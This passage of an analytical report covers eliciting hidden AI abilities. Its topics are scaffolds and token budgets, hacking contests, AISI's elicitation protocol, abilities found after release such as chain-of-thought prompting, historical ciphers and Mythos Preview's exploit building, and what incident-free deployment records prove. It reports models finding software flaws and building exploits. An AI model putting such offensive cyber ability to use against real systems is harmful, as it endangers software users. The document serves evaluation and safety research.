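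METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million because too few tokens might have explained its result, but the time horizon barely changed. However, Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check in on the work, and METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report offering the user further help, even though there was no user. METR also thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve both scaffolds.

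Epoch's and METR's results are easier to reconcile if most of the benefit comes from replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one, since METR was already using decent ones. METR could also have missed a modest improvement because its measure is fairly imprecise. METR's researcher doubted that using the version of GPT-5 made for Codex would even double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still matter.

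Some scaffolds may work only because they use more tokens. *NeuReasoner* (2026) tested this with two small models, using a scaffold that makes 11 to 39 model calls for each decision. The models did worse with simpler methods, such as taking a majority vote, that used the same number of calls. This is evidence that the scaffold's structure itself helped, at least for these models.

### Asking outsiders to find better methods

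A single team may overlook a method that another would try early on. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe a set of cybersecurity puzzles on which one study reported a success rate of up to 40% with GPT-4o. Another team later reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have also reportedly used scaffolds to bring out more cybersecurity ability in some newer models than tests before release had found.

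Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted to see whether open competitions could find such methods. In March 2025 they invited teams with AI agents to compete against people in two hacking contests, with $7,500 in prizes. They set the difficulty of the first contest so that one of their own agents would solve about half of the 20 challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19. The best AI entry came 20th out of 403 teams.

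This shows that Palisade's first estimate was too low, but it doesn't show that outsiders were better at elicitation. One of the four top agents was Palisade's own, an ordinary copy of Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest. Palisade also let the teams bring their own systems, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

The second contest is better evidence for asking outsiders to test models. It had 62 challenges, and more than 8,000 human teams registered. The best AI agent, from the team CAI, solved 20 and finished in the top 10%. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. They did badly because Palisade had not built its software to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had been the only tester, it might have attributed the low scores to the models instead of its software.

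Prizes don't guarantee that the right people take part. Palisade invited nine companies that sell AI for offensive security, and none accepted, although one it had not invited asked to join. A competition also needs puzzles that organisers can safely publish, which rules out testing many of the most dangerous abilities.

### AISI's elicitation protocol

Trying many methods creates the opposite risk, that the best-scoring method works well only on that test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a tester tries 20 equally good prompts. By luck alone, the best prompt will score about 59% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about nine points. Epoch warns of the same risk when testers adapt a scaffold to each model.

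AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, gives a checklist for avoiding such mistakes. METR (2024) had earlier recommended giving a model good tools and the best available scaffold, but described its recommendations as partly informed guesses. AISI's checklist focuses more on how to run the experiment.

The tester first measures a baseline, the score under an ordinary method, because a later score of 60% means little without one. The checklist also includes specifying the type of analysis and running a small pilot study. A pilot can expose serious failures unrelated to ability, like the missing connection in Palisade's agents. METR found another such failure when its scoring software rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks.

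Next, the tester separates the tasks used to improve the method from those used for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on AISI's protocol, suggests three sets with no tasks in common:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | Trying things by hand and reading what the model does |
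| Tuning | 70–80% of the tasks | Comparing prompts, settings and tools |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the tasks | Measuring the final score, once tuning is over |

In the 20-prompt example, the winning prompt would score about 50% on the evaluation set, so the false gain would disappear. The network calls tuning and reporting results on the same tasks one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

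Holding tasks back for evaluation makes the final score less precise. If 25 of the 100 tasks are held back and the true success rate is 50%, the score will typically be off by about 10 points, so a real gain of 8 points could easily go unnoticed. With FrontierMath's twelve problems, the evaluation set would contain only two to four. McFadyen and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by using the same simple methods on every test, but they probably missed gains that a specialised scaffold would have produced.

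During tuning, AISI's testers try different prompting techniques and check that the model is using its tools properly. They report failures as well as successes so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The network also recommends recording every setting that testers tried and discarded, so that readers can judge a score knowing, for example, that the final prompt was the best of 200.

AISI also considers what attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and access to computing power could do. This gives a practical way to decide which methods count as feasible.

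The protocol is better at preventing false gains than at finding real ones, because a held-out set can confirm that a method works but can't reveal whether a much better one exists. To judge whether the token budget is large enough, AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the hardest task they can solve keeps getting harder as the budget grows. Even if the difficulty levels off, that result applies only to that way of using the model. On HealthBench, for example, separate attempts succeeded where longer ones had not.

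### When more effort pays

Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, which is how AISI explains the differences between tests. For example, a model can run a program or see whether a door has opened, but it can't easily find out whether its medical advice was good. Most of the results fit this explanation, but Humanity's Last Exam fits less well. The models had no tools on that test, yet larger token budgets added 8.3 points even without feedback.

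On hard cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. A serious tester can still afford these runs. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,600 at that average.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, each success takes an average of 40 million tokens at the small budget and up to 167 million at the large one. A business with many similar tasks might reasonably choose the small budget, but someone assessing a dangerous ability should not, because the model may solve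 some tasks only with the large budget, and an attacker may care about only one of them. The budget with the lowest cost per success can therefore be well below the budget needed to find the most the model can do.

Longer tests also take time, and testers have less of it between releases. AISI's *Optimal stopping* makes this point and introduces a free tool that ends testing early where the estimate is already stable and continues where it is uncertain. Testers can use the time saved on tasks where more attempts might still change the result.

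Improving a scaffold can take longer than running a larger test. Raising GPT-4o's score to 92% took five weeks, more than half of the roughly eight weeks that a main model from Anthropic or OpenAI now remains its company's newest. The first few days probably bring much of the benefit. In Palisade's first contest, an agent that took 17 hours of work solved as many challenges as CAI's, which took about 500. But CAI's agent did best in the harder contest, so the extra work may have helped there. A good scaffold usually works on the next model too, which makes five weeks of work easier to justify.

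## Abilities found after release

Once a model is public, people try things that its developer's testers never planned, and some of them work. These cases come closest to what Clark worried about in 2022, that a finished model could do things nobody knew about. But a surprising success with a public model is not always a late discovery. The developer may have known about the ability already, or may have updated the model since its release. For a case to count, five things should hold:

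1. The weights are the same as at release.
2. The release date is known, at least roughly.
3. The date when someone first showed the ability in public is known too.
4. The method is known, and it did not give the model the answer.
5. Nothing indicates that the developer already knew.

The fifth condition can rule a case out but can't confirm one, because developers publish only some of their test results.

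### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known case involves the phrase "Let's think step by step." GPT-3 works by continuing a text, so a prompt that ends with "The answer is" makes it produce a number immediately, before it can work through the problem. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) ended the prompt with this phrase instead and let the model write out its reasoning. They then gave the reasoning back to the model and asked for the final answer. The phrase contains no arithmetic, and they used it unchanged for every kind of question.

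"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved models' scores on reasoning problems. Its best-known results came from text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The added phrase raised the model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

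The original GPT-3 shows the lag more clearly because it had been out since mid-2020. Nearly two years later, adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised its MultiArith score from 3.3% to 19.0%. The phrase still didn't bring out all of the model's ability. GPT-3 scored 44.3% when given eight worked examples that showed each step, compared with 8.1% when the eight examples gave only the answers.

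The lag from GPT-3's release is shorter, about 6 to 18 months, if it ends when the idea was first published rather than when its value became clear. Kojima and colleagues point out that Reynolds and McDonell used the phrase "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" in 2021. Reynolds and McDonell treated it as a trick for one arithmetic problem and did not measure how much it helped in general. When Kojima and colleagues tested the phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 72.2% on MultiArith, almost as high as with their own phrase.

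People mainly lacked the idea of asking for the reasoning first, not the exact wording. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrases that encouraged reasoning, and even the worst scored 45.7%, while irrelevant remarks such as "It's a beautiful day" didn't help. Testing the idea on a small model would also have been misleading, because the phrase made almost no difference to versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer.

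Some of the reported gains had little to do with reasoning. One puzzle asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone, and the phrase raised the model's score from 12.8% to 91.4%. Guessing should score about 50%, so 12.8% suggests that many answers were in the wrong format. When the researchers asked for the answer in a different way, the model scored 53.8% without the phrase and 87.8% with it. Changing how they asked made little difference on MultiArith, so the arithmetic result is sound. The phrase brought no clear benefit on common-sense questions.

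### Chess in game notation

The programmer Slatton (2023) reported on 18 September that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a new OpenAI model, played chess at an Elo rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting he rated at 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and produced no illegal moves. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and casual player, connected the model to the chess site Lichess and lost to it, but one of his colleagues beat it.

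Unlike ChatGPT, this model continues a text instead of replying in a conversation. If a user gives it the written record of a game so far, the natural continuation is the next move.

Slatton had previously concluded that GPT-4 could not play chess. He had tried detailed instructions, board descriptions and step-by-step reasoning, but it still lost badly to a very weak chess program. After his success with the new model, he blamed the earlier failure on the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The prompt probably mattered too. Willison (2024) described later experiments in which three examples of the task greatly improved a model's play. The experimenters also had the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. Slatton's first result shows that failing to find an ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it, even when a skilled person has tried several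 methods.

It is less clear that OpenAI was surprised. According to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted by Willison, GPT-4's training data included chess games in standard notation, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Someone at OpenAI had evidently selected those games, so the company may have expected the model to learn some chess. But the paper describes GPT-4, and Slatton succeeded with a different model. He also called that model new, so the lag was probably a few days at most, and the case barely qualifies as capability overhang.

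### Historical ciphers

In autumn 2026 people used public models to solve dozens of old ciphers, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September. The solutions began about two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

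One of the solved texts was an 1809 military letter to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal, and the model decoded the letter in about six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model transcribed the marks and broke the code, tasks that normally require different specialists. The letter had not had a "full reading" before, so earlier readers may have deciphered parts of it. Euronews' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026) came out on 2 October, so the lag between the model's release and this discovery was at most 29 days.

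In another cipher story, both the success and the lag after release are too uncertain to use as evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, passed on a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. A reader replied with a link to a document that claims to refute the solution, though the refutation could be wrong. The document's web address contains the date 1 September, the day Anthropic released the model, so the attempt may have taken place before the release.

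The timing suggests that older models could not have solved these ciphers, at least not easily. Hobbyists had been working on such ciphers for years, and some of them would probably have noticed if GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 could crack most of the list. But one well-publicised success leads many people to try the same thing, which could also produce a sudden wave of solutions. Someone could check by giving GPT-5.4 Pro the same scans without internet access. If it solved them, then models had been able to solve those ciphers since the spring.

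Schneier thinks the result fits a general pattern of AI doing well at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. People already knew the models could read images, write programs and work for hours, but they learned only in September that these abilities together were enough to solve old ciphers.

Tomokiyo's list is unusually good evidence because it existed before the models did. Most people don't report it when a model fails to do what they wanted, but unsolved ciphers stay on the list. The list therefore gives a rough success rate, with more than half solved in about a month, though it doesn't record how many attempts people made. It is also limited to problems people already knew they wanted to solve, and OpenAI could have tried those before the release.

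### Mollick and Blender

On 18 September 2026, 15 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Overhang* that he didn't know the model could operate Blender, a complex 3D animation program, "until it did". Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, had given the model a copy of his forthcoming book and asked for a trailer told from the perspective of an AI, without mentioning Blender. The model built an animated scene in Blender, wrote a script, and worked out how to add voices, music and sound effects. It finished the film in 45 minutes.

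Mollick then asked for an action-movie version. The model made a draft in Blender. When he asked for something more cinematic, it used the draft as a storyboard, operated a video generator through his browser and edited the results together. He gave some creative feedback but didn't know exactly how the model was doing the work.

This case fails the test because Mollick was describing what he himself had learned. Other users, or OpenAI, may have known about the ability from the start. The case is an example of the user gap, which is mostly what Mollick means by the overhang.

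Still, the model picked the tool when Mollick asked for a film, whereas Kojima and colleagues had to think of a phrase and Slatton had to choose a format. If agents often choose their own methods, users will come across some abilities without looking for them, which should shorten the lag, but only for abilities that help with something users have asked for. Mollick also notes that he chose the projects himself and knew enough about them to see where the model went wrong.

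### Was Mythos Preview's ability new?

Security researchers have argued about whether a class of abilities had gone unnoticed in older models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found serious flaws in widely used software. These included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model. Several security companies soon replied that public models could find the same flaws.

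Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working method of using that flaw. The evidence that Mythos Preview's abilities were new is much stronger for building exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about 3 months ahead.

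*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results from two of the hardest tests. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of 898 known flaws within two hours each, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's main model in February. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program for 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model did so for any flaw with the same scaffold. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but outside researchers designed both tests. The AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially on long simulated attacks.

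An older model could still have had an exploit-building ability that these scaffolds failed to bring out. One other model on the ExploitBench scoreboard gained full control using a private scaffold, but for only 2 of the 41 flaws. That number would probably be larger if a better scaffold accounted for most of Mythos Preview's lead.

GPT-5.5 quickly caught up with Mythos Preview on some tests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had completed it. According to Epoch, there is confusion about how the two compare partly because some testers had an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

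#### Tests with older and smaller models

Older models may have had an unused ability to find flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and some notes on the function's role. All eight found the flaw in a single reply, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time. Only one of the eight fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

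Fort, who works at AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, acknowledges that he had already chosen the right function for the models to examine and that the prompt may have encouraged them to report something. After a reader asked about false alarms, he ran six of the models three times each on the faulty function and on the repaired one. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code.

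These models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw in the faulty code as in the repaired code. If they flagged every sound function as often as they flagged the repaired one, then in a program with 1,000 functions and one flaw, they would flag the flawed function and about 666 sound ones. The false alarm rate may be lower in practice, because most ordinary code looks much less like the faulty function than the repaired version does. But an expert would still have to sort through the reports, so the models' success on the isolated function doesn't show that they could have found the flaw in a whole program.

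Two other companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 with different amounts of help, so its results show how much that help matters. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the model on the same two flaws with a simple request to find the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in the single function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more elaborate method, in which Vidoc chose the file, the model divided it into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece.

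| What Opus 4.6 received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file and a simple request (Semgrep) | Right function in 7 of 8 runs, but only after a wrong first answer | Missed in 8 of 8 runs |
| The file, divided up by the model itself (Vidoc) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Only the faulty function (Semgrep) | Found in 8 of 8 runs, with some details missing | Complete in 1 of 8 runs, mostly right in the other 7 |

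The OpenBSD result is the clearest sign of an evaluator gap. Opus 4.6 went from never finding the flaw to finding it every time, with no change to its weights. Differences in grading could explain part of the change, since Vidoc judged its own results and Semgrep used a stricter scoring scheme. Vidoc also gives no count of the false reports its agents made. In Vidoc's tests, GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD flaw, and both models only partly identified flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

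Academic researchers found less. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, without internet access. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The models usually picked a different plausible problem in the same file.

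These figures are weak evidence of what older models could have done before April. GPT-5.5 came out after Anthropic's announcement. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but they give the identifier of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. They limited each stage of an attempt to 250,000 input tokens and 15 minutes, which is little for this kind of work. They conclude that the public evidence isn't yet enough to separate the effect of a model's capability from the effects of the scaffold and the amount of searching.

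#### Search effort or a better model

Unlike Mythos Preview's users, all of these testers knew that a particular file or function contained a serious flaw. This is the main objection in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that people often cited AISLE's result as if it showed that a cheap model could find such flaws in a large program when simply asked to.

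AISLE then tried giving the models less help. *System Over Model* reports that the company's software used small models to search entire programs and flagged the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. The software also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. For *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran the same software with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run complicated that result. AISLE's experiment is better evidence than the test on the isolated function, but the company built its software when it already knew about the flaw.

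Records of newly reported flaws could help show whether older models could have found the same flaws, but spending on searches rose as the models improved. Epoch counted serious flaws at 21 organisations, and the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners, so older models might have found many of these flaws with a comparable budget.

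The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, offers a fairer comparison because it had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch infers that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could. This inference may be too strong, because curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world and may have few serious flaws left for any model to find.

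Older models therefore probably had more ability to find flaws than people were using, but this does not meet the test for late discovery. AISLE had been using public models to find flaws since mid-2025, and outsiders had confirmed more than 180 of them. Anthropic also knew that older models could do this, because it had worked with Mozilla to find flaws in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.6 before it announced Mythos Preview. The gap came mostly from how little people had searched, and only slightly from an ability no one knew about. The companies in the dispute, including Anthropic, also had products to sell.

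### Have the lags shortened?

Four cases pass, including Liam Price's proof of the Erdős problem in April 2026. The lag for that case is based on the assumption that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro together with GPT-5.4 on 5 March.

| Ability | Model and release | First shown | Lag | Method | Did the developer know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps | GPT-3, mid-2020 | 2021; measured in May 2022 | 6–18 months; nearly 2 years until measured | A short phrase | No sign of it |
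| Chess at about 1800 Elo | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | 18 September 2023 | Probably days | The written record of a game | Possibly |
| Proof of an Erdős problem | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | April 2026 | 4–8 weeks | A single prompt | No sign of it |
| Reading the 1809 cipher | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | By 2 October 2026 | At most 29 days | A scan and six hours of work | No sign of it |

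These four cases can't establish a trend toward shorter lags, because they were chosen for being striking. The lags in 2026 are much shorter than the lag for GPT-3, but the shortest is from 2023.

Lags also look shorter for recent models because people have had less time to find their abilities. GPT-6 Astra has been out for only three months, so every ability found in it so far has a lag of three months or less. Any ability that takes two years to find won't appear in a table like this until 2028. In the earlier illustration, where people find half of a model's remaining abilities every six months, the average lag of the abilities found would be 1.4 months at three months after release and 8.7 months after many years. Comparing a new model with an old one would therefore make the lag seem to have fallen to a sixth of its old value, even though people were finding abilities no faster.

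The cases also differ in breadth. Asking GPT-3 to reason step by step improved its results on many kinds of problem, while the proof and the cipher are single results. People may find single results quickly and still take years to notice an ability as general as step-by-step reasoning.

The lag between release and discovery has plausibly shortened for problems on public lists, such as Erdős's problems and Tomokiyo's ciphers. Far more people now try each new model than in 2020, and they know which problems to start with. These cases provide almost no evidence about abilities that aren't on anyone's list. They show that late discovery happens, but not how often, because an undiscovered ability leaves no record.

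A long delay in finding an ability matters more when companies replace models quickly. At the recent average of 58 days between main models, one company would release about twelve in the nearly two years between GPT-3's release and the paper by Kojima and colleagues. The phrase they discovered worked even better on a later model, adding 61 points to text-davinci-002's MultiArith score and only about 16 to the original GPT-3's. Studying GPT-3 longer would therefore have taught researchers something about its successors too. Until someone tried the phrase, evaluators were underestimating several generations of models at once.

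## What a record without incidents can prove

The observed-use argument infers a model's future safety from its record in deployment, and both Anthropic and METR have reasoned from deployment. Such a record can't show what a model would do when used in a way no one has tried. For example, records of GPT-3's use could not show how much asking it to reason step by step would help until someone tried it. How much a clean record proves also depends on how many chances the model had to cause an incident and whether anyone would have noticed one.

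### The rule of three

Suppose a model has had n independent chances to cause some kind of incident, each with probability p. The probability that it caused none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 trials without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%. The true rate may be zero, but if it were above 0.3%, the chance of seeing no incidents in 1,000 trials would be less than 5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the bound to about 0.46%.

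A record of n trials without an incident is compatible with about three incidents over the next n trials, however large n is. That may be acceptable if an incident is a rude reply, but not if it is a disaster.

The n in this formula must count only trials in which the incident could have happened. Suppose a model has completed 10 million sessions without an incident, but only one session in 10,000 used the ability that could cause one. Then n is 1,000, and the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.3% per relevant session.

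If people keep using the model in the same way, this correction doesn't change the forecast. The next 10 million sessions will include another 1,000 relevant ones, and 0.3% of those is three incidents, the same number a developer would get by counting all 10 million. But if someone publishes a scaffold that makes the ability much more useful, and relevant sessions rise to 1% of the total, the next 10 million sessions will include 100,000 relevant ones, and the clean record is compatible with about 300 incidents.

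| Past sessions that used the ability | n | Upper bound per relevant session | Incidents compatible with the record in the next 10 million sessions, if 1% are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| None | 0 | No bound | Up to 100,000 |

In the last row, nobody has used the method that brings the ability out, so the record provides no direct evidence about that ability, even if it includes billions of other sessions. The other rows assume that the scaffold only makes relevant sessions more common. If it also makes the model more capable in each session, the old bound no longer applies.

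Undetected incidents and trials that aren't independent can also reduce n. If the developer would notice only one incident in ten, 1,000 relevant sessions count as only 100, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the 1,000 sessions came from 20 companies that each ran the same job 50 times, n may be closer to 20, which gives a bound of about 14%.

### Estimating how much use is still unseen

A developer can't count the relevant sessions for an ability that nobody knows about. But it may be possible to estimate how much future use will differ from anything in the record. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, does this with a simple count:

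share of future use that is of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

If a developer sorts 1,000 sessions by kind and finds 25 kinds that appeared only once, an estimated 2.5% of future sessions will be of kinds not among the 1,000. This is because a session removed at random has a 25 in 1,000 chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case its kind would not appear among the other 999.

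The estimate can be far off in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz (2003) for N independent observations. With 95% probability, the error is no more than:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

For 1,000 sessions, the guarantee limits the error only to 16 percentage points, which is of little use. For 10 million sessions, the limit is 0.16 points. When the estimate is zero, that still allows 16,000 of the next 10 million sessions to be of unseen kinds, 16 times the number of relevant sessions in the earlier example. This is a worst-case limit, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

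It is harder to estimate how many new kinds will turn up. If N₁ kinds have appeared once, N₂ twice and N₃ three times, then the expected number of new kinds in t times as much further use is:

t × N₁ − t² × N₂ + t³ × N₃ − …

One more kind that appeared three times raises the forecast by 1 when t is 1 and by 1,000 when t is 10. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses this family of methods to estimate how many theorems language models know. It notes the "extremely high variance" of Good-Turing estimates and uses a smoothed version.

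A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of use. If the developer sorts the 1,000 sessions under headings such as writing and coding, every heading will probably contain many sessions, and the estimate will be zero. If only sessions with identical text count as the same kind, nearly every session will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. Useful categories would group sessions in which the model's behaviour carries the same risk, but to define them the developer must already know which differences between sessions matter. Sorting by subject, for example, would have put an arithmetic question with "Let's think step by step" in the same category as one without it.

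The estimate also assumes that future sessions will come from the same mix as past ones, so even with perfect categories, it can't account for a scaffold that somebody publishes next month.

### The classic results on software

Engineers faced a similar problem when they began using software in aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester could conclude if the software never failed during testing. They assumed a constant failure rate and a tester with no prior opinion about what it was. If the software has already run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

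t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will last another 1,000. The tester can be 95% confident only that it will last another 53 hours. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, the software must first run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

A tester who already has good reason to trust the software can be more confident. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, that earlier evidence counts as b extra hours without failure, so t₀ becomes b + t₀. If b is a million, 1,000 hours without failure add only 0.1%. A tester who finishes a 1,000-hour test expecting the software to last a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test began.

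Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a first failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait 1.1 million years for one copy to fail, and 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. They thought testers of expensive fault-tolerant systems could rarely afford more than ten copies.

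This part of the problem is much less serious for a popular AI model. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A billion relevant and independent trials without an incident would give an upper bound on the incident rate of three per billion. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence for abilities that people use constantly.

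Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the software that judges the results is reliable. They also objected that some readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

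### "Proven in use"

Engineers sometimes accept operating history as evidence. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, a plant can use a component that hasn't been assessed under the standard if the component is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". Among other things, the plant needs a formal system for recording failures that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, records of hours in use and firmware revisions, and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable" to the old one.

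The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets out requirements for making this claim about software only at the two lowest of its four safety levels. The higher of these two allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, a user needs 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show this with 95% confidence.

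Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that the conditions for using these formulas are stricter than many developers realise. Future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, the probability of failure must be constant, and the record must include every failure. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode in a piece of software. The supplier's records omit this mode because it isn't part of normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the historical ones. An undiscovered ability in an AI model is similar, except that even the model's developer may not know about it.

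*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented case to show how a good record can mislead even when the software stays the same. A company has run 100 temperature sensors for half a million hours in total without a dangerous failure. It then installs the same software, with newer supporting chips, in a plant that reaches extreme conditions every day. The sensor's specification allows for such conditions, but in the earlier plants they were rare and always led to a shutdown, after which the software restarted. In the new plant, the chips report several errors at once, the memory for logging them overflows, and the software stops about once every two weeks.

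The rule of three would have put the failure rate at no more than one in about 167,000 hours. The actual rate is one in 336 hours, roughly 500 times higher. When the company fixes the fault, the old version's record does not apply to the new version of the software.

#### Applying the conditions to AI models

The first condition, that the version stays the same, is hard to meet when AI models are replaced often. Anthropic and OpenAI each replace their main model about every eight weeks, and the record for each new model starts at n = 0. A deployed model can also change without getting a new name, as when OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning for more than three weeks.

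Suppose six successive models each complete 1,000 relevant sessions without an incident. Each model's record alone gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its incident rate. Pooling the records gives 6,000 sessions and a bound of 0.05%, but this is valid only if all six models have the same incident rate. Companies release new models largely because those models can do more, so that assumption is doubtful for the abilities that matter most.

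One could instead treat each model as a single trial of the company's methods. If all n earlier products met their safety target, and the assessor began with no opinion about the methods, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will meet it at:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After six successful products, the estimated chance that the next one fails is one in eight. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is a fair sample of the same population as the old ones. Developers could also build trust through a series of small improvements, keeping each in service long enough to collect a convincing record. Eight weeks may be long enough to collect that record for a common use, but probably not for a rare one.

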